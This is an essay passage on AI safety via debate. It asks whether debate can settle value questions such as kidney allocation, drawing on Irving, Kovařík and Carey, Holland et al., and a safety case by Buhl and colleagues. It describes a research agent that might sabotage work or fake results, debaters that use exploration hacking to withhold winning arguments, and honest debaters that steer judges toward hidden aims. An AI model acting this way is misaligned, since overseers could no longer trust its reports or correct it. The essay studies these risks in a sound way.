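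An opponent can also point out a bias that the judge would not have noticed. People who reflect alone find this difficult because they look for the bias with the same biased judgement. The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some evidence that an opponent helps people correct mistaken beliefs about facts. A mistaken value may be harder to correct, since the opponent cannot cite a record that shows the mistake.

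The proposal does not require anyone to write down a consistent theory of human values first. Irving and Askell argue that it makes sense for debaters to try to convince a person who relies on rules of thumb, intuition and emotion. Irving added that amplification can lead people to first ask how they should decide, and then how to decide that. A debate about choosing between two patients can instead begin with the answers "the younger patient" and "the older patient", and turn to theories of fairness only if a debater shows that they affect the choice.

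### Does the judge need good values to begin with?

Debate might make a person's judgement worse if they start with bad values. Irving and Askell described it as an amplifier. A debater can win by revealing a judge's bias if the judge is willing to set it aside once it is revealed, or by confirming the bias if the judge enjoys hearing it confirmed. They suspected that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. They did not know whether most people were above it, and warned that the threshold might vary from question to question.

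Yudkowsky faced a similar difficulty and wrote that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." His system would need a good enough method for working out what people want before it could work out how they would want that method improved. People cannot judge every training debate, so researchers need AI models that predict how human judges would vote, and Irving had the same concern about these models. If such a model had to understand human values fully before it could judge, researchers would have to solve the original problem before training the debaters. Irving called the matter unresolved, but he hoped that judging would be easier than debating, because a judge can often check whether one statement is consistent with the next without producing the whole argument.

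Yudkowsky answered that the starting point need only be good enough to lead to a better one. To improve the starting point for debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, taking a majority vote, or giving more weight to people who judge well. They cite research in which cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how prone people were to belief bias. Measuring these traits might identify people who reason carefully, but such people can still have bad values. Choosing judges for their values would require the researchers to decide which values are good.

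A debater can sometimes correct one value by appealing to another. Suppose a committee member believes that patients who damaged their kidneys by drinking deserve less help, but also that nobody should lose medical care because of an illness. A debater could argue that addiction is an illness, and the member would then have to revise one of the two beliefs. If the member had no belief that conflicted with the first, the debater could correct their facts but would have no value to appeal to. People who reflect alone have this problem too, and so does every method of moral reasoning if Knight is right that moral principles cannot be derived from morally neutral facts. But debate can do more harm than solitary reflection when the judge's worst values are strong, because it adds an opponent who searches for those values in order to win.

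### What if people have no coherent values?

The phrase "what the person would conclude without their biases" may suggest that everyone has a complete set of sensible preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. The economist Robert Sugden, quoted in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, denies that a human being is a perfectly rational agent trapped inside "an error-prone psychological shell". A committee member might favour the younger patient after thinking about lost years of life and the older one after thinking about fairness to people in a queue. Neither way of thinking is obviously a bias, so removing biases might not reveal which patient the member "really" prefers. People in the studies by Keswani and colleagues sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same pair of patients again, as one would expect if some of their preferences were unsettled.

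Irving and Askell accept much of this objection. They do not expect people's values to fit any consistent philosophical account, and they say it is not obvious that debate will work in such a messy setting. They reply that a conversation can still help a person whose values are inconsistent. Yudkowsky also allowed for people who contradict themselves, such as someone who would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. He called this "muddle" and wanted his system to act less on muddled wishes. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

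In Rawls's method, a person revises their principles and judgements until the two agree. This can create a coherent view that the person did not have before, and it could still be their own. Debate might help people do this even if Sugden is right. But the debaters would then be helping to form the judge's values as well as discovering where those values lead, and the order or emphasis of their arguments could affect the result. It would be misleading to describe the verdict as the conclusion the judge would have reached without the debate, particularly if the judge could have reached more than one coherent view.

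### What if reflection leads somewhere terrible?

A person's moral views can be consistent and still appalling. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), the philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagine someone whose considered judgements include the belief that people are morally required to kill at random occasionally. That person could follow Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium correctly, adjusting their other beliefs to fit this one, and still end up with an unreasonable view. A defender of the method could insist on starting only from reasonable judgements. Kelly and McGrath reply that whatever makes those judgements reasonable would then provide much of the justification that the method was supposed to provide.

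Some philosophers have modified the method in response to such worries, and others think the critics misunderstand it. Baumberger and Brun argue that reflective equilibrium requires a person's beliefs to agree with each other and enough of them to have some credibility of their own. The second requirement could exclude the random killer, but someone would have to say which beliefs are credible. *In defense of reflective equilibrium* (2013) rejects the charge that the method is just high-minded navel-gazing and attributes it to misconceptions. Knight defends the method but calls it "Fallible" in his subtitle. Philosophers can accept that equilibrium sometimes goes wrong if they treat it as evidence about what is right, but not if they define the right answer as the one a person would give in equilibrium.

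Having to convince a present-day judge gives some protection against terrible conclusions. A judge who follows a series of plausible steps to the conclusion that people should kill at random can decide that one of the steps must have been wrong. Rawls's method permits this, since a person may give up a principle because of what it implies. A judge who accepts the logic and then gives up a premise may be reasoning well, even though this can look like belief bias, which means calling an argument illogical because its conclusion is unwelcome. The protection depends on the judge finding the conclusion terrible, so it would fail if the judge already believed that people should kill at random, or came to believe it gradually over many debates.

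When Perry asked whether someone might reason for a long time and arrive at something horrible, Irving conceded that people should worry about that. Perry suggested that reflection would tend to lead people to the truth, and Irving replied that this was an assumption. He also said that bringing one person to reflective equilibrium could be disastrous if it was the wrong person. He hoped debaters could win by showing that a question was too dangerous to decide. His example was locking in people's present values, which he would reject even if reflective equilibrium supported it. He therefore does not treat reflective equilibrium as the final standard of what is right, because he would overrule it based on his present conviction that people should remain free to change their minds.

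## The view that debate about values rewards persuasion

In a debate about facts, a debater who lies should eventually have to say something the judge can check. Sceptics think a debater with a bad moral case may never have to, because the debate may end in a disagreement about how much weight to give a consideration. The judge can settle that only by consulting their own sense of what matters, so the debater who influences that sense more wins. Training debaters on such verdicts would make them more persuasive, whether or not their answers improved. The people who proposed debate raised several of these worries themselves, and later critics have added to them.

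### The last step of a debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate how a lie should fail with a game about a photograph hidden from the judge. Each debater may show the judge one pixel and cannot lie about it. The honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. The liar, who has claimed the photograph shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar then needs another story that fits everything both of them have said, and eventually they disagree about a single pixel. The honest debater reveals it and wins. Often nobody needs to reveal a pixel, because a debater who could expose a false claim about a colour but doesn't has in effect accepted it.

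The game stops working without the pixel. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

A debate about the kidney can narrow the way the photograph debate did. One debater says that the older patient has waited six years longer. The opponent asks why waiting should count, and the first debater answers that the hospital promised everyone on the list a turn. The judge checks and finds that the hospital promised only to treat everyone fairly. The debaters then argue about what fairness requires. One says it is unfair to make someone who has waited seven years wait again, and the other says it is unfair to let a 30-year-old lose 25 years of life so that a 60-year-old can gain 12. The judge cannot look up which is more unfair. If the debaters continue, each new reason will be either another value or a fact that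 the other side can accept without changing its position.

Here the judge has a sense of fairness to draw on, which they lacked with the coin. Debaters could do no more than inform that sense if it were steady, but in the repeated-choice study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes changed their answers when nobody was trying to persuade them. A debater that had practised on thousands of judges might learn which descriptions sway a choice like this one.

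### Judges who will not move

A judge with a firm but mistaken moral view causes the opposite problem because of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. For example, many people would accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because they know that roses are flowers, although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers.

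Irving and colleagues consider a debater who opens with a false claim that the judge already believes. The opponent's reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. To defend each premise, the opponent would have to start further lines of argument, and the debate has room for only one.

On a factual question, the honest debater might still win by steering towards something the judge can see, such as a pixel. But suppose a committee member is convinced that patients without children have a weaker claim to treatment. A debater could show that this conviction conflicts with the member's other beliefs, but belief bias would make the argument seem weaker than it is, and the debater would have nothing visible to settle the matter. To win, a debater would do better to accept the conviction and argue that it favours its own patient. Irving and colleagues think strong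 debaters would probably learn to influence belief bias. They say this would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

This argument depends on some moral views being mistaken. A sceptic who also holds that moral questions have no true answers cannot easily use it, except against judges who are mistaken by their own standards. A judge is also sometimes right to resist a clever argument against a moral conviction.

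### Debate as an amplifier

If debate amplifies the judge's existing tendencies, training could make both problems worse. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns that AI systems might learn to put policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing. Debaters would learn to use the code more if the judge responded to it without noticing, and to avoid it if the judge recognised it and objected.

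The paper calls its idea of a threshold for judges "only intuition", because many judges might fall between clearly good enough and clearly not. It also cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how sharp a threshold can be in a simpler case. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, that falls to about 16%. Whether adding judges helps or harms therefore depends on whether each is right more than half the time. Researchers can check this for questions with known answers, but not for the kidney question. The votes also would not be independent if all the judges read the same debate, since a phrase that sways one judge may sway most of them.

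A judge could also be reliable on familiar questions but unreliable on the ones debaters choose to raise. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai compared human values with machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. He saw no reason to think people's values are free of similar weaknesses, and worried that even "aligned" AI systems might unintentionally corrupt those values. He argued by analogy and did not measure how often people's values fail in this way. But the analogy fits debate fairly well, because each debater searches for whatever will change the judge's verdict, and researchers find adversarial examples through the same kind of search.

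In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai also discussed how status games distort conversations about morally important decisions. In the kidney case, a debater could say that any decent person would make a particular choice. A committee member whose colleagues will read the verdict might then make that choice to look decent.

### A model of when truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model to find out when the most persuasive answer is also the most accurate. One of their examples is the non-technical question of which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. But they assign every answer a distance from the truth, so they assume that each question has a true answer.

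Kovařík and Carey analyse a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a list of features, w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …), each a number between 0 and 1. A question asks for the value of a function f of those features, which is also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole list, and each names a number as its answer. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge can verify a feature, so lying about one would not help a debater, and the game leaves out such lies.

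The judge starts with the correct probability of every possible world. At the end, the judge's estimate, f̂, is the expected value of f given the features the debaters revealed. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater scores |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second scores the negative of that. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ therefore wins.

The true answer wins if the debaters have enough turns. If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone, so neither can gain by giving a false answer. If it depends on even one more feature, the winning answer's error can reach 1, the maximum, and for some questions the average error is ½.

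Some questions are also harder for one side to argue. If a hospital followed all twenty of its safety rules, an honest debater has to show that it followed each one, while the opponent only has to avoid showing any of this. A debater can stall by revealing what looks like a serious problem, so that the opponent has to use a turn to reveal the feature that fixes it. On other questions, the judge keeps siding with whoever spoke last.

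The model gives better results when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Each feature then adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. Each debater reveals its N strongest pieces. The judge's final log-odds are the starting value plus the total for yes minus the total for no, regardless of speaking order. Both debaters then have the same single best answer, and its error depends only on how unequal the unrevealed evidence is on the two sides. Kovařík and Carey also show that a debate can come close to the truth early if each feature's influence has a known limit and these limits shrink quickly down the list.

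The kidney case depends on four numbers: the 25 and 12 years of life the patients would gain, and the one and seven years they have waited. If these are the features, four turns each should be enough for truth to win. But the committee knew all four numbers before the debate began and still could not decide. It lacked the function f, which maps the numbers to an answer. The kidney debaters disagree almost entirely about f, but feature debate does not allow that disagreement, because the judge knows f from the start and the debaters can reveal only features.

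The assumption about independent evidence fails for a similar reason. To treat seven years of waiting as evidence, the judge would need to know how much more common such a wait is among patients who ought to receive a kidney than among those who ought not to. A judge who knew that would already know how much waiting should count.

Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, and they warn that the failures they describe might become normal with such a judge. This kind of bias is fairly easy to correct, because the starting probabilities stop mattering once the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, as long as the judge had not ruled out the actual world. But a judge who gives waiting time the wrong weight will still do so after seeing every feature.

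A defender could define f as what this judge would conclude after long reflection. f is then well defined if that reflection would lead to a single conclusion, but the model also requires the judge to calculate with f, and nobody can calculate what they would conclude after long reflection. Still, the model does not prove the sceptic right. Real debaters can argue about f itself, and Kovařík and Carey expect that it would help to let debaters make broader claims and hold each other to them. Their proofs show that truth can win when the judge knows how to turn the facts into an answer, but do not cover a judge who still has to learn how.

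### True statements that steer the judge

A debater can steer a judge without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who says it is unsafe is right and proves it, but chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may also form a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

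They describe the debater's aims as Φ + λΨ, where Φ measures success at the assigned task, Ψ measures success at a hidden aim, and λ is how much the debater cares about the hidden aim. If several arguments would win, the debater can choose the one that best serves Ψ. Holland and colleagues study this in a debate about a long computation with random steps. One debater reports the probability that each step will produce a 1. An opponent can challenge a report, which the judge then tests by drawing samples. The first debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, up if some hidden hypothesis is true and down if it is false.

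If Δ is small enough, the shift leaves the debater's chance of winning within about 1.5 percentage points of the probability that the computation itself gives the answer the debater defends. But the information about the hidden hypothesis in the judge's record grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the record contains nearly all there is to learn about the hypothesis. The proof assumes that no step is nearly certain to go one way.

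The numbers are less alarming than the title suggests. The permitted Δ is at most 1/2,400, so Δ²T stays below 1 unless the computation takes nearly six million steps. The theorem also concerns information in the record, and a judge might never notice that information or believe what it implies. Holland and colleagues worried about how the framing of true evidence affects people, but they did not test people, and the computation in their model has a correct answer.

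The bridge example bears more directly on values than the theorem does. The steering there is a side effect, and the verdict is correct with or without it. In the kidney case, steering could decide the verdict. One debater can truthfully say that the younger patient stands to lose 25 years, and the other can truthfully say that either patient would gain at least 12. Neither statement can be refuted, and the judge's choice of patient may depend on which statement stays in mind.

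Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which lets the opponent challenge the average of the last W reports as well as a single report. This catches a persistent shift too small to detect in any one report, but it gives the judge more work. In their theorem, an accurate debater still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater whose shift exceeds the new limit wins less than 1% of the time. The check works because each report has a correct value. But to measure how far the descriptions in the kidney debate lean, someone would first have to define a neutral description.

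### Can a debater lie about a value?

If moral answers are neither true nor false, a debater cannot misreport them. Some anti-realists instead think that all moral answers are false, in which case both debaters are defending falsehoods.

One reply is that lying depends on what the speaker believes. Someone who tells a friend that the last train has gone, while believing it has not, is lying even if the train has gone. Similarly, a debater lies if it argues that the younger patient should receive the kidney while believing that the older one should. This holds even if moral claims only express approval, because the debater would be expressing approval it does not have.

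*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an informal debate between two people who understood quantum computing. They debated how fast a quantum computer could solve a difficult logic problem, a question with no proven answer. Both held the same view, but one argued against it. The liar described a supposedly fast method. When the honest debater demanded an exact definition of one step, the definition conflicted with the rule that probabilities add up to one, which the honest debater quoted from Wikipedia. All the judges identified the liar. The paper offers this only as an illustration, but it shows that people can tell a sincere debater from an insincere one without a known answer. The judges could do so because the liar had to invent a method, and the method broke a rule of physics.

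Defining a lie as a claim the speaker doesn't believe restores the difference between an honest debater and a dishonest one, but not the reason to expect the honest one to win. A debater who falsely claims that a photograph shows a dog has to invent facts about the photograph, whereas one who insincerely argues for the younger patient can use exactly the arguments a sincere debater would, so nothing in the debate would reveal the insincerity.

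Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers its network computed at earlier steps. They say this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The opponent would know that the debater did not believe its own answer, but would still have to convince the judge of this. Even if it succeeded, the judge would learn only that the debater was insincere, and an insincere debater can still defend the right answer about the patients.

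An AI debater may also have no moral beliefs to misreport. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. Such a system could sincerely defend whatever the judge is most likely to accept. In self-play, if two copies of one system share a moral view but defend different patients, at least one of them is insincere. The rules allow both to name the same patient, but then the judge may never hear the case for the other patient.

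Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest. They decided against it because they had no definition of honesty, so the debaters could have agreed on a consistent set of lies. Instead, they rely on each debater to expose flaws in the other's arguments. If a debate about values has no flaws left to expose, the debaters still have a reason to compete, but being honest no longer gives a debater an advantage.

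### How defenders can answer

A defender can object that the sceptic treats every change of mind as persuasion. Suppose a committee member judging the debate changes their view because a debater points out that the younger patient is unlikely to match another donor. That is a good reason to change it. The sceptic needs a standard for telling manipulation from good argument, and a defender can then use that standard in the debate. One possible standard is whether the judge would still accept the change after learning what caused it. If a vivid description changed the verdict, the opponent could restate the same facts plainly and ask the judge to decide again. This would expose some manipulation, but not when the judge is happy to have been swayed.

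Irving and colleagues make a similar argument about messages that could take control of a judge's mind. They think a single short sentence is unlikely to do this, so debaters should have to keep their statements short. The opponent would then have a chance to point out the attempt before it succeeds. Kovařík and Carey mention holding a second debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this may be harder to judge than the original question. That seems likely for questions about values, since the judge would need a view about which appeals are fair.

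Training the judges is a more ambitious answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility of finding or training "superjudges", by analogy with the amateurs in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project who predicted world events better than many professionals. These amateurs stayed accurate for years, and brief training in probability improved the predictions of forecasters in general, even one or two years later. But Tetlock could identify good forecasters by checking whether the events they predicted happened. Researchers could pick out good judges on factual debates and hope that their skill carries over to moral ones. The paper suggests that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer where expertise does not, but researchers could not confirm this by counting correct moral verdicts.

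Researchers could also restrict how debaters argue. In the same paper, Irving and colleagues suggest that people may judge better when debaters make calm, factual statements, but allow that the opposite may be true. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found less belief bias in people with strong negative emotions, and studies of whether time pressure has an effect had conflicting results. A rule against emotional language could also favour one side in a debate about values. For example, a debater loses nothing by stating 13 extra years of life calmly, but a calm account of seven years of waiting may leave out the suffering that makes the wait matter.

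*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* proposes, as its strongest measure, giving up on questions that people judge badly and stopping AI systems from pretending to answer them. Irving and colleagues likewise accept honest ignorance but think successful lies could be disastrous. This reply concedes part of the sceptic's case, but it limits the damage if someone can tell which questions to give up on. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to that, because a judge misled by a debater may feel as sure as one who has understood the arguments.

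## The view that debate should be kept to factual questions

Debate could be useful even if it never settled a question about values. An AI company might use it to check its systems' research and leave decisions about what is good or fair to people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes such a plan. Its four authors, including Irving, work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They limit debate to "conceptual and empirical questions related to AI R&D" and exclude questions that involve value judgements.

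### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues consider an AI agent, somewhat more capable than people, that does research inside an AI company. They worry that it might sabotage this work, for example by faking results. The company keeps the agent in a data centre with no outside connection and sends it technical questions, such as how a program that operates a computer should store information for reuse. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research, but cannot run code.

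The argument that the agent is safe has four steps:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing its strategy.
2. Near that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small after the company starts using the system, because debates keep checking its work and the company keeps retraining it on the verdicts.
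4. So few mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody can confirm the second step by comparing the system's answers with known ones, because the company wants answers that people could not find or check themselves. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary process that would take too much computation to run. It generates every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge assess every path through them. The company would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, and that the process's answers are mostly true.

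The fourth step requires a low-stakes setting. If ρ is the most harm a single decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before retraining, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake. Suppose sabotaging a paper takes 20 bad actions, and the agent makes an average of one mistake per run of 1,000 actions. The company resets the data centre so the agent cannot spread the 20 actions over several runs.

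Buhl and colleagues say their argument "is not strong with current techniques". One large gap is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids certain winning arguments during training so that training will not reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for detecting this but no reliable method.

### Why the plan leaves out values

Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to average out during training, but not systematic errors, which a debater can learn to exploit. They chose AI research partly because they expect people to be less systematically biased about it. They think moral and emotional bias is probably rarer there, although judges will still reason badly at times. Researchers can compare judges' verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but in fields without such answers they can only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases.

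The second step also needs a definition of a mistake. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so the system's error rate is meaningful only for questions that have correct answers. If the ethics committee cannot say whether a verdict about the kidney was wrong, it cannot estimate how often such verdicts are wrong.

The plan still depends on value judgements, which people make outside the debates. The company chooses which research to do and which outcomes to treat as unacceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to help reduce hazards throughout a system's life. If the company followed that practice, it would probably have to make more decisions about which harms matter most.

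A later post from the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests a different kind of limit. It excludes no subject, and assumes only that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob also has a rule, R, that picks out answers from the judge that he rejects, and he may replace those answers with any others. The limit on his rule is

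Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for questions x drawn from a distribution μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of rejections Bob is allowed to make.

In the kidney case, Bob could reject the judge's opinion that 13 more years of life outweigh six more years of waiting. Alice would then need an argument for the younger patient that does not rely on that opinion. If she has none, and a debater for the older patient has the same difficulty, the debate supports neither patient. This would let people ask about values while blocking answers that depend on a single doubtful judgement.

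But someone has to choose ε and decide whether μ covers the questions people normally meet or the stranger ones that debaters raise. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could set ε without ground truth, and pointed out that Bob might be able to reject every answer relevant to one question, since those would be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. A reply suggested comparing judges with larger and more expert teams, or raising ε until debate stops making progress and then lowering it slightly. The reply acknowledged that the second method sets ε based on competitiveness rather than safety.

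### Winning by showing that a question cannot be decided

Buhl and colleagues propose that the company monitor developers' questions to keep them within scope. If debaters could abstain, they could themselves identify questions they should not answer. In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues require a debater that admits ignorance to show that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, a debater could win any debate by saying it did not know.

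In the vacation example, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that the traveller would rank above any advantage of Alaska. If Bob says that Bali has better beaches, Alice can reply that Alaska has glaciers, and the traveller may be unable to say which matters more. If Bob shows that the traveller can afford Bali but not Alaska, the glaciers no longer help Alice.

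Only the traveller can say whether beaches and glaciers are comparable, but Irving and colleagues also describe a version that the rules of a game can settle, so the judge needs no opinion about what is comparable. Alice abstains from saying who would win a board game, claiming that it will last too long for a debate of 100 moves to settle. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the game can be decided in time. Otherwise, Alice was right to abstain.

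The plan by Buhl and colleagues includes another way for a debate to end without an answer. It uses prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, breaks her case into smaller claims and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. This is meant to stop debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the example of a proposed change to a computer program. Bob may doubt that any single test is proof, so Alice has to provide tests that together make it likely that the code is correct.

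This version works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues say it gives no answer when a question is unstable. Suppose the case for the older patient depends on the claim that waiting matters more than extra years of life, and the judge thinks this claim is 51% likely to be true. A small change could reverse the conclusion, so the debate would give no answer. But requiring stability does not screen out mistakes that the judge makes with confidence. A judge with a firm prejudice against patients without children might be 95% sure that such patients have a weaker claim, and small changes in that probability would not change the conclusion.

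### How much abstention is too much?

Abstention creates what Irving and colleagues call a balance issue. If judges accept it too readily, the best strategy may be to argue that nobody can know anything for certain, which would make debate useless. For example, if a debater has a 50% chance of winning with "the younger patient" and a 60% chance with "nobody can decide", training will favour the second answer whether or not it is true. If judges are too reluctant to accept abstention, training will favour confident answers to questions that nobody can settle.

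Developers can easily detect the first problem by counting how often debaters abstain. The second is harder to detect. If a debater gave an answer when it should have admitted ignorance, and its opponent couldn't convince the judge of this, the record would look like that of an ordinary debate.

Irving and colleagues describe a related difficulty with simulations that involve chance. If one debater presents a plausible result, the other can present an equally plausible one that supports a different answer. This may show that the simulation cannot settle the question, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against reasonable results. The tactic may be even easier to use in debates about values, because most practical decisions involve some value that favours the other side. Researchers could remove a necessary fact from factual questions and count how often debaters correctly abstain.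 This would measure whether debaters recognise missing information, but not whether they recognise values that cannot be compared.

### Can large ethical decisions wait?

Abstaining does little harm if people can safely take longer to decide. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said that debate might work for a broad class of tasks but not for deciding what humanity should do over the long term, or for resolving every disagreement in metaethics. He thought people could set such questions aside until the risky period of AI development had passed. They would still have to deal with immediate dangers, including threats to human survival.

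Irving acknowledged that this assumes delay is safe. Perry added that delay is safe only if people coordinate and have no incentive to go ahead with whatever they think best, and Irving agreed. For example, if one country postpones a decision about whether parents may select embryos for intelligence and another country allows it, the practice may spread before the first country has finished deliberating.

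*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when people disagree, an AI system could choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right. A city that cannot agree on a speed limit could start by repairing a dangerous junction, if both sides support that. When no such action exists, the paper recommends leaving the matter for people to discuss further.

Critics can object that doing nothing is also a choice. If the city keeps its speed limit while people discuss it, some people may suffer injuries that a lower limit would have prevented. The paper's reason for hoping that inaction is safe is that it matches what would happen without powerful AI. On this reasoning, the city council is no worse off if a debate ends in abstention, because it can still vote as it would have before.

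This reply works only if the abstention does not change what the council does. If members treat it as a reason to postpone the vote, the existing limit stays in force, so a debater who wants to keep it can aim for abstention without having to show that it is right. The council could reduce this advantage by announcing beforehand what it will do if the debate ends in abstention and letting the debaters criticise that plan like any other answer.

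### Are research questions free of values?

Another objection is that nobody can limit debate to facts, because facts and values are too closely connected. Applying a value correctly can depend on getting a fact right. In an example from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a rule that mentions gender can only work if the AI system recognises gender accurately. The paper cites tests of several commercial gender classifiers that made errors on 1% of white men but failed to recognise black women up to 34% of the time. The objection is that research also depends on values.

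Some of the work that Buhl and colleagues would give their system seems to involve values. Developers would ask for help in prioritising research, and debaters would argue about whether a paper is "informative relative to the original question". Developers rarely specify a goal completely, which weakens a defender's reply that they choose the goal and the system only works out how to reach it. Suppose they want a method that removes an AI model's knowledge of how to produce toxins, and the most effective method also makes the model worse at answering medical questions. If the developers have not decided how much medical knowledge to give up, the agent will have to decide.

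Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), three of whom also wrote the 2025 plan, identify a broader problem in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that AI safety research involves many "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge. For example, an agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to design the test and how to interpret the results. A judge may assess these choices wrongly even when they don't involve moral values. Training can make this worse, because an agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

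Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose two safety tests each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they share a blind spot. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence could underestimate the risk by a factor of ten, even if the report on each test was correct. Bowkis and colleagues warn that existing forms of debate may not work for such research, because they have no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

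This weakens one reason for limiting debate to AI research, namely that people would be less biased about it. In an online comment, Irving also named automated safety research as a case where systematic bias could make the method fail, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues likewise warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors when they supervise more capable AI systems.

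Someone who wants to keep debate to factual questions can still separate one important value judgement, how much risk to accept, from the research. The agent could estimate the probability that a new system is safe, and people could decide whether that probability is high enough to use the system. But they may choose badly if the estimate is wrong.

The distinction between facts and values is only a rough guide to where debate will work. An employer can be confident that an applicant's name should not affect a hiring decision, although this is a value judgement. Bowkis and colleagues point out that many nineteenth-century physicists accepted, without good evidence, the factual claim that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. The institute (UK AISI) describes methods such as debate as ways to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. On that description,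 debate could handle some questions of value and would fail on some questions of fact.

### What deployed models already do

AI systems already answer questions that involve values, whatever researchers decide about debate. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 with Claude, the AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They used a language model to classify conversations as subjective if Claude's replies required significant interpretation rather than relying mainly on facts. This group included 308,210 conversations, or 44.0%. Human reviewers checked a sample and found the classification 94% accurate.

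A much smaller share of conversations probably involved moral questions. Huang and colleagues counted any consideration about how to respond as a value, and the most common ones in the subjective conversations were helpfulness (23.4%) and professionalism (22.9%). The figures come mostly from conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so they may not describe current use. But some requests clearly involved questions about how to live or treat other people. When users asked for relationship advice, for example, Claude often brought up healthy boundaries.

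A defender of the restricted view could suggest that assistants give people the relevant facts and let them make the value judgements, but this would be hard to do consistently. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who complains that their job does not suit them. Claude might suggest trying to change the role, which reflects a concern for personal agency, or using it to learn new skills, which reflects a concern for professional growth. Neither suggestion makes an explicit claim about what the person ought to value. An assistant that offered only facts would still have to choose which facts to mention.

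An AI could avoid the choice by refusing to answer, but that would be a large change from how Claude has behaved. Claude strongly resisted the user's values, by promoting opposing ones or refusing the request, in only 3.0% of the subjective conversations, and usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. A student who asks which career to choose would probably get little help from an assistant that refused to answer whenever money conflicted with personal fulfilment.

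Buhl and colleagues designed their plan for research inside an AI company, so it does not require assistants to stop giving such advice. Developers can train assistants in other ways, such as writing down principles for the assistants to follow. Those methods also depend on somebody's judgement about which answers are good, and that person may have the same biases as a debate judge. A defender can accept this and still oppose using debate to train assistants on questions of value because, as the sceptics worry, debate might reward persuasion.

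## The view that judges with different values must decide together

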